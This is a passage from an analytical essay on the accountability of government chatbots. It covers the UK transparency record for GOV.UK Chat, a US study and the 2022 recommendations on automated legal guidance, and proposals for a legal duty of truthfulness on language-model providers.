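The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (ATRS, 2023) avoids the distinction. It calls for public bodies to publish a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with the public, and it gives a council chatbot as an example. But the standard is mandatory only in central government. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* recommends it to the wider public sector without requiring it, so the council could lawfully publish nothing. In June 2026 the GOV.UK search index held 155 pages of this record type, according to *Document type*.

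GDS published a record for GOV.UK Chat on 7 October 2025. Much of what outsiders know about how the chatbot works comes from this record, which lists the model, the supplier, the accountable official's job title and an email address.

The template is less helpful about mistakes. Under appeals and review, GDS wrote, "No decisions are made or assisted by the tool." That is a fair answer to a question about decisions, but it let GDS complete the entry without explaining how someone could get a wrong answer corrected. GDS also describes how it tests the chatbot and claims that the current version is "beating industry standards", but the record doesn't name those standards or include an accuracy figure.

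The record was also out of date. In June 2026, a month after the official launch, it still described a four-week test with at most 2,000 users, after which GDS would remove access. Most teams need only three to five hours to write a new record, according to the UK government's guidance, so updating this one can't have taken long.

The record could still help someone in the carer's position indirectly. It mentions the test questions and stored conversations that GDS holds, so a journalist or carers' charity would know what to request under the Freedom of Information Act.

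### A study from before language model chatbots

The most detailed work on official information tools as a distinct problem is American and predates the chatbots described here. For the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, Blank and Osofsky reviewed federal agencies' automated guidance and interviewed the officials responsible. The tools included the tax authority's Interactive Tax Assistant, the immigration service's Emma and the student aid office's Aidan.

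The Interactive Tax Assistant asks a fixed series of questions and then gives an answer. Blank and Osofsky found that its answers sometimes departed from the law by simplifying it, which could help or hurt the taxpayer.

One rule can produce both errors. Suppose a woman, on medical advice, has a lift installed in her house for $10,000, which raises the value of the house by $4,000. US tax law lets her count the difference, $6,000, as a medical expense. If a tool tells her that medical equipment counts, she claims $4,000 too much. If it tells her that home improvements don't count, she gives up the whole $6,000.

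The first error is more likely to come to light than the second. The tax authority may audit the first woman, but it has no reason to write to the second, who paid more than she owed. The tool's answer also does not bind the authority. The Interactive Tax Assistant has carried a disclaimer that its answers do not count as written advice under the law that cancels penalties caused by such advice.

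### The 2022 recommendations

The Administrative Conference based Recommendation 2022-3, *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies*, on the study. It advised agencies to make clear that a tool is not human and to be open about its limits when the law is unsettled or depends heavily on the facts. It also advised them to fix errors promptly, let users report them, keep a public, searchable archive that explains each change, and show when they last updated the tool.

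On reliance, the Conference recommended giving users a dated written record of the conversation. It also asked agencies to consider whether people who rely on the tool in good faith should be protected from penalties, and to announce their position prominently, but it didn't tell them to honour wrong answers.

Most of this suits a language model well. With a dated transcript, the bus driver would not have needed a screenshot, and a public archive of changes could have shown whether somebody altered America.gov's instructions in its first two days. But agencies can't follow the Conference's recommendation to publish every scripted question and answer, because a language model's answers don't exist in advance. The nearest equivalent would be to publish the list of pages in the index, the system prompt and a large set of test questions with the chatbot's replies.

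The recommendations bind nobody, and there seems to be no public count of the agencies that follow them. Some later federal measures overlap with them:

- On archiving, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) explains to agencies when AI inputs, outputs and audit trails count as federal records. This may preserve the evidence, but it isn't a public archive.
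- On correction, M-26-04 requires suppliers of language models to provide a way for users to give feedback, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*.

No federal agency appears to have promised to protect people who rely on its chatbot's answers. But in 2021 the tax authority made a limited promise about its published answers to frequently asked questions. Taxpayers who reasonably rely on them in good faith can avoid some penalties if an answer turns out to be wrong. The tax authority also began keeping dated copies of the important ones. Extending this promise to a chatbot would be harder because the agency would need a reliable copy of each conversation, but the transcript that the Conference recommended would provide one.

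### A duty on the company that made the model

All of these rules and recommendations leave it to the agency to ensure that the answer is true. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, would put a duty on the model's provider. They worry less about obvious inventions than about "careless speech", their term for plausible, confident answers with subtle inaccuracies, oversimplifications or bias. The carer's answer is a good example.

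"Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?" finds few such duties in EU law. These mostly bind particular professions, sectors or state institutions, and tend to be vague. The paper therefore proposes a new duty on providers to minimise careless speech by aligning their models with the truth through open, democratic processes and by drawing on a wider range of sources. It identifies a German ruling that held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions as the most promising legal basis.

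Two of the other routes they examined now look less promising. The Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026, compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a benefit someone failed to claim.

Some of the paper's account of the technology is also outdated. Wachter and colleagues described true answers as "an accident of probability" and human feedback, but retrieval and web search have made that much less true. Their worry about subtle errors has held up better, since omissions were the most common fault in the 2026 study of election answers.

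One objection to the duty is that somebody must decide what is true. Bassini (2025), in *Speech without a Speaker*, notes that disinformation is not necessarily illegal. A duty to tell the truth could therefore make companies answerable for statements that a person may lawfully make, and a government could use it to punish answers it dislikes. This objection is serious for a duty covering politics or history, but much weaker for the earnings limit of a carer's benefit, where the law sets the limit and the state itself is giving the answer.

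The bigger difficulty with official chatbots is that the provider may have done nothing wrong. If the agency left the page on care costs out of the index, a model that accurately reports the pages it is given could still give the carer the wrong answer. A provider can reduce the number of conditions its model leaves out, but it can't know which of the agency's pages are missing or out of date. The agency would need to share the duty, and it isn't clear that the proposal covers agencies, because it applies to commercial applications.

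A wider range of sources would help with some official questions and not others. It would help with questions about autism, where the CDC's page is false. The earnings limit has one correct figure, and a chatbot that also consulted forums and old news stories would probably do worse.

The United States already imposes something like a truth duty through its contracts. OMB memorandum M-26-04 carries out a 2025 executive order under which federal agencies should buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully and prioritize scientific inquiry and objectivity. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

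The supplier owes this duty to the agency, so a misled user can send feedback but can't enforce the contract. The agency also judges whether the supplier has complied. For example, if Gemini contradicted the CDC's page on autism, the officials who rewrote the page might call that a breach, even though a scientist would call the answer truthful.
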